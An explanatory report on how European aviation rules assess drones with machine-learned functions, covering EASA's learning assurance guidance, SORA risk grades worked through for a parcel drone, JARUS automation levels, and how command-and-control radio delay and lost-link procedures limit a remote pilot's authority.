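### Research on generalisation and robustness

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on a model's error rate on data the developer hasn't collected. Classical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to replace testing. For example, a bound of 140% is true of any classifier, since no error rate can exceed 100%. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing on diverse and difficult data.

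EASA commissioned a research project on the problem, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP). EASA (2024) described three topics when it announced the project's final report: whether data are representative, how to guarantee generalisation, and how to guarantee that both the model and its training algorithm are robust. The consortium reviewed existing research, evaluated complex aviation use cases, and identified and assessed some methods and tools. It also proposed a generic development pipeline as a practical version of the W-shaped process. EASA used the first findings to improve Issue 02.

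MLEAP did not settle which methods a developer should use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that regulators still offer no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. A developer can therefore know it should provide a generalisation bound without knowing which calculation EASA would accept. This uncertainty probably matters more to a small drone company than to Airbus, which has the resources to discuss it with EASA at length.

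EASA allows for evidence that falls short. Under objective SRM-01, the developer decides whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection, such as a monitor that can shut the model off and hand over to a conventional backup. EASA considers the extra layer more likely to be needed as either the AI level or the criticality rises. It can make up for partial learning assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics work.

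### The ceiling on criticality

EASA also limits how much can depend on a trained model. Under Issue 02 of its guidance, it will initially accept only applications whose AI components contain no items at development assurance levels A or B. EASA cites limited experience with the guidance and the lack of accepted methods for some of the harder objectives. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

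EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside an AI component. In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes perform a critical function with two independent items and develop each to a lower level than a single item would need. EASA's rule prevents developers from claiming this reduction for neural networks that may not be independent. For example, a drone might land only where two networks agree, but if the developer trained both on images from the same summer, both may misclassify thin ice as concrete.

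The ceiling is awkward for landing-site selection because a learned selector is most useful over towns, where a wrong choice is also most likely to kill someone. Safe sites are rare there, and a map can't show which car parks are full. If the safety assessment puts the selector at level A or B, EASA won't accept it under Issue 02, however good the test results are. The developer would have to redesign the drone so that less depends on the selector.

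EASA's Proposed Issue 03 appears to loosen assurance requirements in some cases. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a possible one-level reduction in the required assurance level for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, which EASA calls a "net safety benefit". The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum level, and an EASA governance board would judge each case. The post also mentions strict criticality limits for off-the-shelf models, but does not discuss the general limit on levels A and B.

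There is a reasonable argument for the credit. Without the selector, even an imperfect one, a drone about to run out of battery may fall wherever it is. A rule based only on the selector's failures could keep the selector off the drone and leave people less safe. Such an improvement is also easier to demonstrate than a very low failure rate. If one in ten emergency descents currently ends badly, about 150 independent trials without a failure would support a claim that the selector has reduced this to below one in fifty.

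However, the selector may also activate when nothing is wrong. Suppose that a million flights include 100 real battery emergencies, and the selector reduces the bad outcomes from ten to two. Suppose it also misreads the battery on one flight in a thousand and lands the drone unnecessarily. If one in fifty of those 1,000 extra landings goes badly, they add 20 bad outcomes. The total then rises from ten to 22, so the operation as a whole is more dangerous even though emergencies are much safer. A governance board would need to ask for evidence about ordinary flights as well as emergencies.

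Developers could gather some of this evidence through what EASA calls "shadow operations", which the post also describes. The selector would run on ordinary flights without controlling the drone, and the developer would record when it would have activated and where it would have landed the drone. The recordings would cover many separate flights in real conditions, which helps with the independence problem. They would not show whether the drone could have completed the landings.

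### Landing-site selection at different grades

Suppose the developer first offers the selector at level 1B, where it marks three fields and the pilot chooses one. The developer must provide the learning assurance that applies at the selector's assurance level, plus explanations that let the pilot judge the suggestions. EASA wants each explanation to be clear, valid and available at a suitable time. A pilot with forty seconds of battery left would get little use from a heat map of the network's activity, but "flat grass, no people seen, 30 metres from a road" might be enough.

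At 2B, the selector chooses a field and begins the descent, but the pilot can still object. The developer therefore also has to design how the drone handles objections. If the pilot rejects the field, the drone should respond, offer an alternative it can still reach, and show why its choice is better if the pilot is about to choose a worse one. The developer would have to test these exchanges with pilots, including cases where the pilot is wrong. Most of the additional work seems to be on this interaction, and the evidence about the network's visual perception may be much the same as before.

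The move to 2B can also affect the assurance level, even though EASA treats the two criteria as largely independent. At 1B, the safety assessment may give some credit for the pilot's ability to reject a bad field before the drone moves. At 2B, the pilot has to notice the mistake and stop a descent that has already begun. If the assessment finds that pilots often can't do this in time, the selector may need a higher assurance level because its wrong choices are more likely to cause harm.

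Two operations can have the same AI level and the same exchanges between pilot and drone, yet need different depths of verification because the consequences of failure differ. Along a remote pipeline, where the selector chooses among clearings in a fenced corridor, a bad choice will probably break only the drone, so level D may be plausible. Near villages, the assessment might require level C or higher. Level C leaves fewer objectives to the developer's discretion than level D, and it requires statement coverage and more detailed review for the conventional code around the network.

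Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a system that has already gone through approval at the low end of authority and failure severity. The tool, from Collins Aerospace, recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a calculation that needed far more computing power. Collins deliberately chose a level D function in which the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice. The company gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The FAA also considers drones suitable for gaining early experience with AI, because the risk is often lower than on crewed aircraft.

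Much less is known about which objectives the selector would have to meet at 3A, where it would land each drone in a fleet and a supervisor would intervene only after an alert. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that its work on Level 3 would probably increase the number of objectives. Some existing ones would also become more important, such as EXP-19, under which the end user should learn about unsafe operating conditions early enough to correct them. Because a supervisor at 3A depends on alerts, the developer would have to verify those alerts about as thoroughly as the landing choice.

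Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect any Level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035. This is one trainer's reading of EASA's plans, given as advice to flight schools, so it may be a poor guide to small drones.

### Draft rules and an unfinished standard

In NPA 2025-07, EASA proposes to turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications. EASA told Halldale that developers would classify a system by its authority, with safety impact as an additional criterion. They would define an operational domain, show that their data represent it, keep the datasets independent of one another, and set measurable performance indicators for use in service. EASA also proposes to limit the criticality of AI systems at first and to prohibit safety-related models from learning during operation. If the bridge drone met an unfamiliar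 kind of solar roof, it would not be allowed to adjust its own network. The developer would have to retrain the model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled process.

Commenting on the proposal, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. EASA wants to maintain existing safety standards too, but it accepts that people may not be able to follow a network's internal logic completely, and it relies on data, testing and extra protection to compensate. Taken literally, the association's position would probably exclude the landing-site selector, since no engineer can read a large vision network the way they read code.

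The association worries that a model may operate outside its operational design domain and produce a made-up answer with no warning to the user. EASA's monitoring objectives address this risk, but they will help only if the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. That ability is hard to prove, because the developer has to test the monitor on inputs the developer did not anticipate.

Specifications of this kind usually rely on an industry standard for the details. The standard for machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. It comes from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE that has worked on AI in aviation since 2019. The committee's slides from an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a first issue that covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft up to level C, but only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning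 before they enter service. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement yet on guidance for levels A and B, so a developer seeking either level could not simply wait for the standard.

The draft also leaves out human factors, so it deals mostly with the severity side of EASA's scheme and offers little help with the teamwork objectives at 2B. The committee is drafting a separate report on human factors.

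According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support the new rules, while the FAA thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA would rather see requirements and evidence for properties such as expected error, confidence, and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For example, a landing-site selector could have a good development record and still be bad at recognising water, and the FAA wants to find that out by examining the selector.

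EASA's worry about timing looks justified. An earlier version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2025 as the publication target. By August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026 and working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked use cases due in mid-2027.

Drone operators are also waiting for EASA's second proposal, planned for 2026. The rulemaking's terms of reference list both main drone regulations, 2019/945 and 2019/947, among those EASA intends to amend. But EASA's list of its recent AI work for the September conference included only the first proposal. For now, assurance requirements for operators in the specific category will come mainly from SORA and its own grade, the SAIL.

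## How drone risk assessment sets assurance

An operator applying to fly in the specific category first assesses the risk of hitting people on the ground or in other aircraft, then uses that risk to work out what evidence the authority will want. How much the software decides hardly affects the assessment. The usual method is SORA, from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation authorities that drafts common drone rules. It produces a grade from I to VI, called the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL).

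The EU currently has two versions of SORA. EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted version 2.5 but left version 2.0 in force, and national authorities are managing the change. According to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025), Norwegian operators could submit new applications under 2.0 until 31 March 2026. Norway's authorisations last two years, so some flights approved under the old version will probably continue into 2028. The United Kingdom has had its own adaptation of version 2.5, called UK SORA, since April 2025.

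The EU text of version 2.5 appears in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It is close to the JARUS original, but EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) lists some changes. For example, EASA removed detailed cybersecurity requirements that it considered disproportionate, though it still recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III.

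An "acceptable means of compliance" is a recognised way to meet a binding rule, in this case the article of the drone regulation that requires a risk assessment. An operator may use another method but must show that it satisfies the same article. SORA therefore carries less legal weight than the regulation but considerably more than EASA's concept papers on AI.

### From a safety target to an acceptable failure rate

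SORA is meant to keep uninvolved people about as safe from drones as they are from crewed aircraft. For people on the ground, EASA sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, the target is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours where pilots mostly keep their own distance from other aircraft, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them.

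Whether an operation meets the ground target depends on how often the operator loses control of the flight and how likely each loss is to kill someone. Suppose one loss of control in a thousand would kill a bystander. The operation then meets the target if the operator loses control no more than about once in a thousand flight hours, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 is one in a million. Over a more densely populated area, where a crash is more likely to kill, the operator must lose control less often, and the SAIL rises.

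EASA describes the SAIL as a qualitative level of confidence that the flight will stay in control. One route to approval, based on test flights, attaches numbers to the levels. A designer needs at least 30 hours without a loss of control for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II and 3,000 for SAIL III. By the rule of three, these give 95% confidence that losses of control happen less than once in 10, 100 and 1,000 hours respectively. EASA considers this method infeasible at SAIL V and VI.

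### A parcel drone over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels with a drone two metres across that can reach 30 metres per second. The drone will fly beyond visual line of sight, no higher than 120 metres, over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre.

The company first uses EASA's table to find the intrinsic ground risk class, which depends on the aircraft's size and speed and on how many people live below.

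| Population density (people per km²) | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground area | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Below 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Below 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Below 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Below 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The parcel drone is in class 6. The table uses the highest speed the designer allows, so the company can't lower the class by promising to fly slowly. The most densely populated part of the route determines the class, so the company also can't average the suburb's population density with that of the fields around it. The route includes a buffer on the ground, normally as wide as the maximum height of the flight, where the drone may come down if something goes wrong.

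The company may then claim credit for mitigations that lower the ground risk class. Sheltering lowers it by one if most people below are inside buildings and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof. A parachute lowers it by another one if the parachute reaches medium robustness. Robustness is the lower of the parachute's assurance and its integrity, SORA's term for the safety gain, so the company gets no credit for even a good parachute if the only evidence is its own word. With both credits, the final ground risk class is 4.

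The air risk class runs from ARC-a, where meeting a crewed aircraft is very unlikely, to ARC-d, where encounters are common. It depends on features such as altitude, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the land below is urban. Suppose the suburb starts at ARC-c, and the company convinces the authority that so few crewed aircraft fly there below 120 metres that ARC-b is a better fit. The drone still needs a way to avoid those few aircraft. At this height and class, EASA expects it to do so mostly by descending rapidly.

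The two classes together give the SAIL. In this table, each column is a final ground risk class.

| Air risk class | Ground 2 or lower | Ground 3 | Ground 4 | Ground 5 | Ground 6 | Ground 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| ARC-d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The parcel operation is at SAIL III. It would be at SAIL IV without the parachute or if the authority rejected the argument about air traffic. An operation with a ground risk class above 7 belongs in the certified category.

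The company must also consider the land beyond the buffer, in case the drone flies away. EASA extends this area to the distance the drone covers in three minutes at full speed, which is 5.4 kilometres here. At SAIL III, the weakest of three levels of containment is enough if the average population density there is below 50,000 people per square kilometre. But an open-air event with more than 40,000 people within a kilometre of the flight would require a stronger level, so the company needs to know when events such as local football matches are taking place.

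### Who verifies what

The national authority checks the operation and the crew, while EASA is responsible for the design. The level of design scrutiny depends on the SAIL. At SAIL I to III, the national authority may accept a statement of compliance from the designer. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a design verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI, a type certificate, which airliner designs also need.

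EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2023), which amended SORA 2.0, had the operator provide the statement at the lower SAILs. The designer now provides it, which makes sense because a delivery company seldom knows how the manufacturer tested the flight controller. But it is still a statement, and no independent engineer has to inspect the design before deliveries begin.

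The parachute's robustness affects both the operation's SAIL and what EASA must review. A medium-robustness parachute keeps the company at SAIL III and avoids a full EASA review. A high-robustness parachute would earn another point and lower the operation to SAIL II, but EASA would then have to verify the parachute itself, regardless of the SAIL.

The SAIL also determines how robustly the operator must meet each of 17 operational safety objectives (version 2.0 had 24, several of them repeated under different headings). At low assurance, a declaration is usually enough. At medium assurance, the declaration refers to evidence, which the authority receives during the application unless the applicant has followed a method EASA has published. At high assurance, the authority or a body it designates verifies the claim first.

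For the parcel company at SAIL III, three of the objectives look like this:

- **Operational procedures (objective 8, high):** The company tests its contingency and emergency procedures in flight or in a valid simulation. The tests must cover everything the drone may do in service or be demonstrably conservative, and the authority validates both the tests and the procedures.
- **External services (objective 13, medium):** If the drone's data link uses a mobile network, the company needs evidence, such as a service agreement, that the network will perform well enough for the whole flight. It also needs a way to monitor the service.
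- **System safety and reliability (objective 5, low):** The design must take account of how the drone can fail. The designer's statement may suffice.

The company therefore has to prove its written emergency procedures more thoroughly than the designer has to prove the software that may carry them out. That is reasonable if a trained pilot follows the procedures and the software is simple, but less reasonable if the software has taken over the pilot's role.

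### The objectives that concern people

EASA defines an operation as in control when "the remote crew can manage the current flight situation" without putting people in immediate danger. An operation is out of control when no contingency procedure can handle the situation or when the outcome "highly relies on providence". In the same text, EASA accepts that highly automated drones may fly without letting a remote pilot intervene, and it allows an autonomous drone to execute contingency procedures itself. EASA therefore can't intend a strict reading of its definitions, which would make a flight in which nobody can intervene out of control from take-off. But most of the objectives about people make more sense if somebody can act.

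Objective 18 concerns protection from the pilot's mistakes. Every drone has a flight envelope, the range of speeds and loads within which it flies safely. At SAIL III, no single command from the pilot in normal conditions should push the drone out of that range. From SAIL IV, the protection must also cover several mistakes and emergencies. The objective does not apply if the operator demonstrates that the remote pilot is not in the loop.

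Dropping the objective is logical when the pilot can't steer, because the pilot then can't make steering errors. But a route planner could still put the drone in the same danger by commanding a turn too tight for gusty conditions. Planner faults fall under system safety instead, which requires only low robustness at SAIL III. Taking steering away from the pilot therefore removes one requirement without raising the SAIL to compensate.

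Objective 19, recovery from human error, still applies when nobody steers, because it covers mistakes by anyone involved. EASA's examples are loading a payload so badly that it may fall off and forgetting to extend an antenna mast, which shortens the range of the radio link. Its suggested remedies include safety pins, prompts that a person must acknowledge, and energy monitoring. In the parcel operation, automation would shift many mistakes to before take-off. An employee might enter a parcel's weight as two kilograms when it is five, and no one would be steering to notice the drone struggling to climb. A scale that blocks the launch when the weights don't match would help more here than better manual controls.

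Objective 20 is the human factors evaluation, which assesses whether people can use the displays and controls without confusion or undue fatigue. The designer may rely on inspection or analysis at SAIL III but needs demonstrations or simulations at SAIL IV. At SAIL VI, but not below it, EASA expects the evaluation to check that workload stays acceptable in an emergency, consider likely delays in the emergency procedures and examine how the system should prioritise alarms.

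These are the checks that matter most for a fleet supervisor. One person supervising twelve parcel drones could face three alarms at once, and their ability to cope depends largely on which alarm comes first and how long each takes to resolve. But flying twelve drones over a suburb doesn't raise the operation to SAIL VI. The SAIL table doesn't account for the number of aircraft per person, so the authority would have to ask for these checks on its own initiative.

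Objective 9 requires the same crew training at every SAIL, and only the proof changes. The crew must learn to handle normal, abnormal and emergency situations caused by technical faults, failing external services, human error or the weather. At SAIL III, the company provides theoretical and practical training from an up-to-date syllabus. At SAIL V and VI, the authority validates the syllabus and verifies the crew's skills.

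EASA requires training that suits the operation, so different courses could meet the same objective. The pilot of a hand-flown drone would practise landing in a crosswind, while a supervisor whose only control is a "land now" button would need to learn when pressing it is more dangerous than waiting, for example when the drone is above a busy road. Judging a situation from a few numbers on a screen may well be harder to teach than flying, though a company might treat the supervisor's course as the easier one because it involves less flying.

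### The JARUS methodology for automation

JARUS also has a separate method for describing how people and machines share the work. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (JARUS, 2023) aims to give JARUS members a standard way to assess "functional automation". According to EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation*, the word "autonomy" had caused a lot of confusion, and JARUS wanted a common framework for discussing automation function by function. During the consultation, Unmanned Airspace's *Final call for feedback on JARUS methodology for evaluating automation* reported that the working group hoped the method would help regulators draft rules and operators describe particular operations.

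The scale has six levels. At level 0, a person performs the function without help from the machine. At level 1, the machine supports the person, for example with information, and at level 2 it takes over part of the work. At level 3, the machine performs the function while a person monitors it and intervenes if necessary. At level 4, the person no longer has to watch, and the machine alerts them when something needs attention. At level 5, the person can't intervene in real time.

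Each function gets its own level. On the parcel drone, stabilisation is probably at level 5, since nobody can correct a motor fifty times a second. Following the route might be at level 4, and avoiding other aircraft at level 3 if the pilot watches a traffic display. Choosing an emergency landing site is perhaps at level 2 if the drone suggests three sites and the pilot picks one. An authority can use this profile to see where the operation still depends on a person, such as when the pilot has to choose a landing site within seconds on a flight that otherwise needs no attention.

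Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a separate scale for each stage of a task, from acquiring information to acting on it. JARUS instead divides the flight by task, so that navigation and collision avoidance have separate levels. SORA already combines both ideas for collision avoidance, where EASA sets separate requirements for detecting traffic, deciding what to do, commanding the manoeuvre, executing it and checking the result.

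Unlike JARUS, EASA assigns one fixed AI level to a whole AI-based system and none to a conventional route planner. The JARUS method covers automation of any kind, so the route planner gets a level too.

EASA's single level is simpler to attach to a list of verification objectives, and a developer can't hide a powerful function in a long profile. The function-by-function approach describes the pilot's job much better, but it can miss interactions between functions. If the collision-avoidance function makes the aircraft dive towards a school while the landing function is waiting for the pilot's approval, neither function's level reveals the problem, so somebody has to examine the flight as a whole.

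A third scale, ISO's *Levels of automation of flight control subsystems for uncrewed aircraft systems (UAS)*, is in final draft as an international standard. It also has six levels, from no autonomy at 0 to full autonomy at 5, based on how people and machines divide their roles. A manufacturer could soon advertise a "level 3" flight control system whose level has no fixed relation to EASA's Level 3, so an authority should check which scale a number comes from before drawing conclusions from it.

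### The same SAIL for a pilot and a program

Suppose the parcel company tries three versions of its service. In the first, a pilot steers each drone by hand using live video. In the second, a trained model flies the drone and the pilot can stop it at any time. In the third, the model flies twelve drones and a supervisor responds to alerts. All three use the same aircraft, parachute, suburb and airspace, so they all have a ground risk class of 4, an air risk class of ARC-b and a SAIL of III. Under EASA's AI scheme, the first version has no level if no trained model helps the pilot, the second is probably level 2A, and the third is level 3A.

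If the company instead keeps the third version and changes the place, the AI level stays at 3A but the SAIL changes. Over farmland with 30 people per square kilometre, the intrinsic class is 4. The parachute brings it to 3 without any credit for sheltering, and the operation is at SAIL II. Over a city centre with 20,000 people per square kilometre, the intrinsic class is 7, both mitigations bring it to 5, and the operation is at SAIL IV, assuming the air risk is still ARC-b.

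There is a good case for SORA treating human pilots and programs alike, because a falling drone is just as dangerous to people below whichever one caused the crash. If a program loses control less often than a pilot, a method that penalised the program would make people less safe. Pilots also make mistakes, which several of EASA's objectives address. On this view, the authority should assess how often the operation loses control and let the designer decide how to divide the work between pilot and program.

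The defence depends on measuring how often a loss of control happens, which is difficult when the relevant decisions are rare. Suppose the drone has to choose an emergency landing site about once in a thousand flight hours. The 3,000 failure-free hours that support SAIL III would then include only about three such landings. Even if all three succeeded, they would give 95% confidence only that the trained landing function fails in less than 63% of landings. The same 3,000 hours provide much more evidence about a conventional autopilot, because it operates throughout the flight.

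EASA also lets operators use flight experience to move to a higher SAIL. In its example, an operator approved at SAIL II for areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre flies 3,000 hours without losing control, and may then fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. The conditions must otherwise stay the same, and the operator must show that the denser area brings no new uncontrolled hazard. For a drone with a learned landing function, it almost certainly brings one, because a model that has flown 3,000 hours above meadows must now recognise gardens, trampolines and flat roofs with people on them. Changes to the aircraft must also not undermine the earlier evidence, so retraining the model for suburbs could invalidate some of those hours.

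### Satisfying both schemes

EASA's application form for the specific category has fields for the SORA version, the SAIL and whether the drone flies beyond visual line of sight, but none for an AI level. Flight modes appear only in an optional technical description. The SAIL depends on ground risk and air risk, so an applicant can't convert it into an AI level or vice versa. Both analyses are necessary, and the JARUS profile could connect them by recording which decisions each analysis assumes a person will make.

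The company would complete SORA for the twelve-drone version and arrive at SAIL III. The developer would then classify the learned system as 3A, assess what its failures could do, and collect the learning assurance evidence. Much of this evidence could also support the SORA objectives. Tests of the trained model belong under system safety, and trials of the supervisor's screen belong under human factors. The conditions in which the model works, such as daylight without snow, must match the environmental conditions for safe flight that the flight manual states under objective 23.

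At SAIL III, nobody may ask for the second half of this work, because EASA's AI guidance isn't binding and the national authority may accept the designer's statement about the design. Over farmland at SAIL II, the operator doesn't normally have to demonstrate system safety to the authority. EASA does point to further guidance for SAIL II aircraft with novel or complex features and very little operating experience, and a learned landing function very likely belongs in that group. At SAIL IV, EASA examines the design and can easily ask about the trained model. Close scrutiny of the AI would then begin when the drone reaches the city centre, even though the supervisor had the same limited authority when the drone was flying over the fields.

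A national authority can still ask for more evidence at any SAIL. It should begin by comparing what the applicant says about the remote pilot in each analysis. To reduce its work, a company might make contradictory claims about the same flight. It might say that its pilot is not in the loop, to avoid the objective on protection from pilot errors, and then say that the pilot has full authority, so that the software qualifies for level 2A.

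## How the radio link limits remote authority

A remote pilot can reach the aircraft only through a radio link, so a company that claims its pilot has full authority over the aircraft is also making a claim about that link.

### What the link carries and how engineers measure it

The uplink carries commands to the drone, such as stick movements, a new waypoint or an order to land. The downlink carries position, speed, battery charge and warnings back to the pilot. It often carries live video too, which takes up far more capacity than everything else. If the pilot uses the video to check a landing site, the camera helps control the flight and no longer counts as payload.

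ICAO has adopted common terms for the quality of a C2 link, and Sierra Leone's aviation authority (SLCAA) has copied them into national rules. SLCAA's *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2022) defines a link interruption as a temporary situation in which the link is "unavailable, discontinuous, introduces too much delay, or has inadequate integrity". Engineers have a measure for each fault. Delay is the time a message takes to arrive, availability is the share of time the link is usable, and continuity is the probability that the link keeps working through an exchange that has already begun. Integrity concerns corrupted messages that pass as genuine, such as "descend to 60 metres" arriving as "descend to 6 metres". Error checks catch nearly all corrupted messages, but the sender must then resend them, so a well-protected link turns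 most integrity problems into delay.

A radio link with high availability can still have a long outage. A link with 99.9% availability is down for an average of 1.8 seconds per half-hour flight, or three minutes over a hundred flights. Those three minutes could be 360 half-second gaps, which the pilots may hardly notice, or a single outage in which one pilot loses contact with one drone for the full three minutes.

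A command and control (C2) link may have many components in series or in parallel, according to ITU, the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies. If three components in series are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the link is available about 99.7% of the time. Two parallel links that are each available 99% of the time give 99.99% availability if they fail independently, but that is a poor assumption if both links use mobile networks that share a mast.

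### Delay on direct radio, mobile networks and satellites

A direct radio link can have a very short delay. For the Mavic 3, a small camera drone, the manufacturer DJI specifies a video delay of 120 to 130 milliseconds, depending on the controller. But hills and buildings limit the range of a direct link.

A mobile network lets the pilot fly the drone from much further away. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, sets requirements by type of control in *Uncrewed Aerial System (UAS) support in 3GPP*. A command should arrive within 40 milliseconds if the pilot is steering with a stick, within one second if the pilot is giving waypoints, and within five seconds if the drone is flying automatically under a drone traffic management system. In each case, 99.9% of messages should arrive in time.

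3GPP's reliability target allows one message in 1,000 to be late or missing, which at 25 stick messages a second is one every 40 seconds on average. Losing a stick message hardly matters, because the next one follows almost at once. A single "stop" command has no such replacement, so the drone should acknowledge it, and the control unit should keep sending it until the drone does. 3GPP's figures are targets for network designers, and performance in the air may be worse, because mobile companies point their antennas at people on the ground and a drone at 100 metres can pick up interference from many masts.

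Geostationary satellites orbit 35,786 km above the equator. A signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to go up and come back down, so a pilot waits at least 0.48 seconds to see the effect of a command, and the equipment at each end can add to this. Satellites in low orbit are much closer, which shortens the delay. SpaceX reported in March 2024 that its Starlink network had a median delay of 33 milliseconds at peak hours in the United States. That figure is for ordinary customers, and a median doesn't show the worst delays, which matter most to a pilot.

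For avoiding other aircraft under SORA, EASA allows at most five seconds between the pilot's command and the drone's response at ARC-b, and at most three at ARC-c. At its top speed of 30 metres per second, the parcel drone covers 150 metres in five seconds. If a helicopter is approaching head-on at 60 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 450 metres in those five seconds, before the drone starts to descend.

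### Steering through a delay

Delay makes steering by hand difficult because the pilot is correcting an error that has already changed. Suppose a gust pushes the bridge drone two metres to the left. The pilot steers right, sees nothing happen and steers harder. By the time the picture shows the drone back on its line, it is moving right too fast, and the pilot has to steer left to bring it back.

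In a simple model, delay limits how fast the pilot can correct an error without overshooting. The pilot commands a speed back towards the line equal to k times the error on the screen. If τ is the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time, the error x follows dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ). The drone returns without overshooting only if kτ is no more than 1/e, or about 0.37. If kτ is greater than π/2, the drone's swings across the line keep growing. With a total delay of half a second, the pilot can correct a two-metre error at up to about 1.5 metres per second without overshooting. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the limit falls to about 0.5 metres per second, which may be too slow beside a bridge in gusty wind.

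In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware measured how delay affects pointing with a mouse. Eight people selected targets while the computer delayed the cursor by about 8, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds. From the shortest delay to the longest, the average selection time rose from 0.91 to 1.49 seconds and the error rate from 3.6% to 11.3%. Delay added the most time on small or distant targets. The experiment may understate the difficulty of steering a drone in wind, because a cursor stays in place when the hand stops and a drone can drift. Its longest delay was also shorter than the time a signal takes to travel one way through a geostationary satellite.

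People change their strategy when delays are longer. In *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), William Ferrell studied people operating a remote manipulator with delays of up to about three seconds. The operators made a movement, stopped, waited to see the result and then moved again. This was accurate but slow. A pilot could fly a hovering drone this way in light wind, but a fixed-wing drone can't stop and wait.

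Designers therefore leave fast corrections to the onboard flight controller, and the pilot gives it a target, such as a height or a waypoint. A delay then makes the drone respond late but doesn't make it oscillate. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres per second turns about 22 metres past the point the pilot intended. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed a similar arrangement in 1967, which they called supervisory control. If the link is slower still, the pilot may be limited to a short menu of commands, such as hold, return or land.

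Each of these changes makes the pilot less dependent on the link from second to second, but also leaves more decisions to the drone, such as how to get around a crane on the way to a waypoint. If a trained model makes those decisions, a slow link is a reason to build a system with a higher AI level.

### A lost link, step by step

Suppose the parcel drone is flying over the suburb at 15 metres per second when its mobile connection fails.

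The drone and the control unit exchange short messages at regular intervals, and each detects when the other's messages stop. The link can fail in one direction only, so one side may detect a failure that the other doesn't. If only the uplink fails, the pilot can still watch the drone but can't command it. If only the downlink fails, the pilot can still command the drone but can't see what it is doing. CFI Notebook's *Lost Link*, a training page for pilots, counts either failure as a lost link.

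Most gaps in the link end by themselves, so the drone waits before it reacts. ICAO calls the longest permitted wait the lost C2 link decision time, after which the aircraft enters the lost link state. In PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, the default wait is half a second for a hand controller and ten seconds for the data link to a ground station. In ten seconds, the parcel drone travels 150 metres. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more unnecessary returns. The pilot has no authority during the wait, even though the system hasn't yet declared the link lost.

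The drone then carries out a response that the operator chose before the flight.

- **Hold:** The link may recover while the drone hovers or circles, but holding uses up the battery.
- **Return:** The drone flies back towards an area where the link worked. It may need to climb first, because the straight line home could pass through a tower.
- **Land:** This is sensible over an empty field and dangerous over a motorway.
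- **Terminate:** The drone deliberately ends the flight, for example by cutting its motors and opening a parachute, if a crash here is less dangerous than letting it fly away.

An operator can combine lost-link responses, for example by having the drone hold for thirty seconds and then return. The combined response can still fail if the cause of the outage affects other equipment. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation as well as the command and control (C2) link may leave the drone unable to find its way home.

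Air traffic control also needs to know when the link is lost. An aircraft with a transponder, which answers radar signals with a four-digit code, can switch to code 7400. The United States has used 7400 for lost links since 10 November 2016, and ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft agreed to the same code, according to *Proposal on Issuance of a Secondary Surveillance Radar SSR Special Purpose Code* (2020) by CANSO, which represents air traffic control providers. A controller who sees the code knows that the pilot can't steer the aircraft, but still needs to know the preset route, which the pilot can explain by telephone. The parcel drone probably has no transponder, so its pilot would have to rely on the telephone.

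In the United States, the standards organisation RTCA has published DO-400, a set of lost-link procedures intended to be comparable to those for a crewed aircraft whose voice radio fails. The procedures were not yet official FAA guidance when Unmanned Airspace covered them in *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS in case command and control link*.

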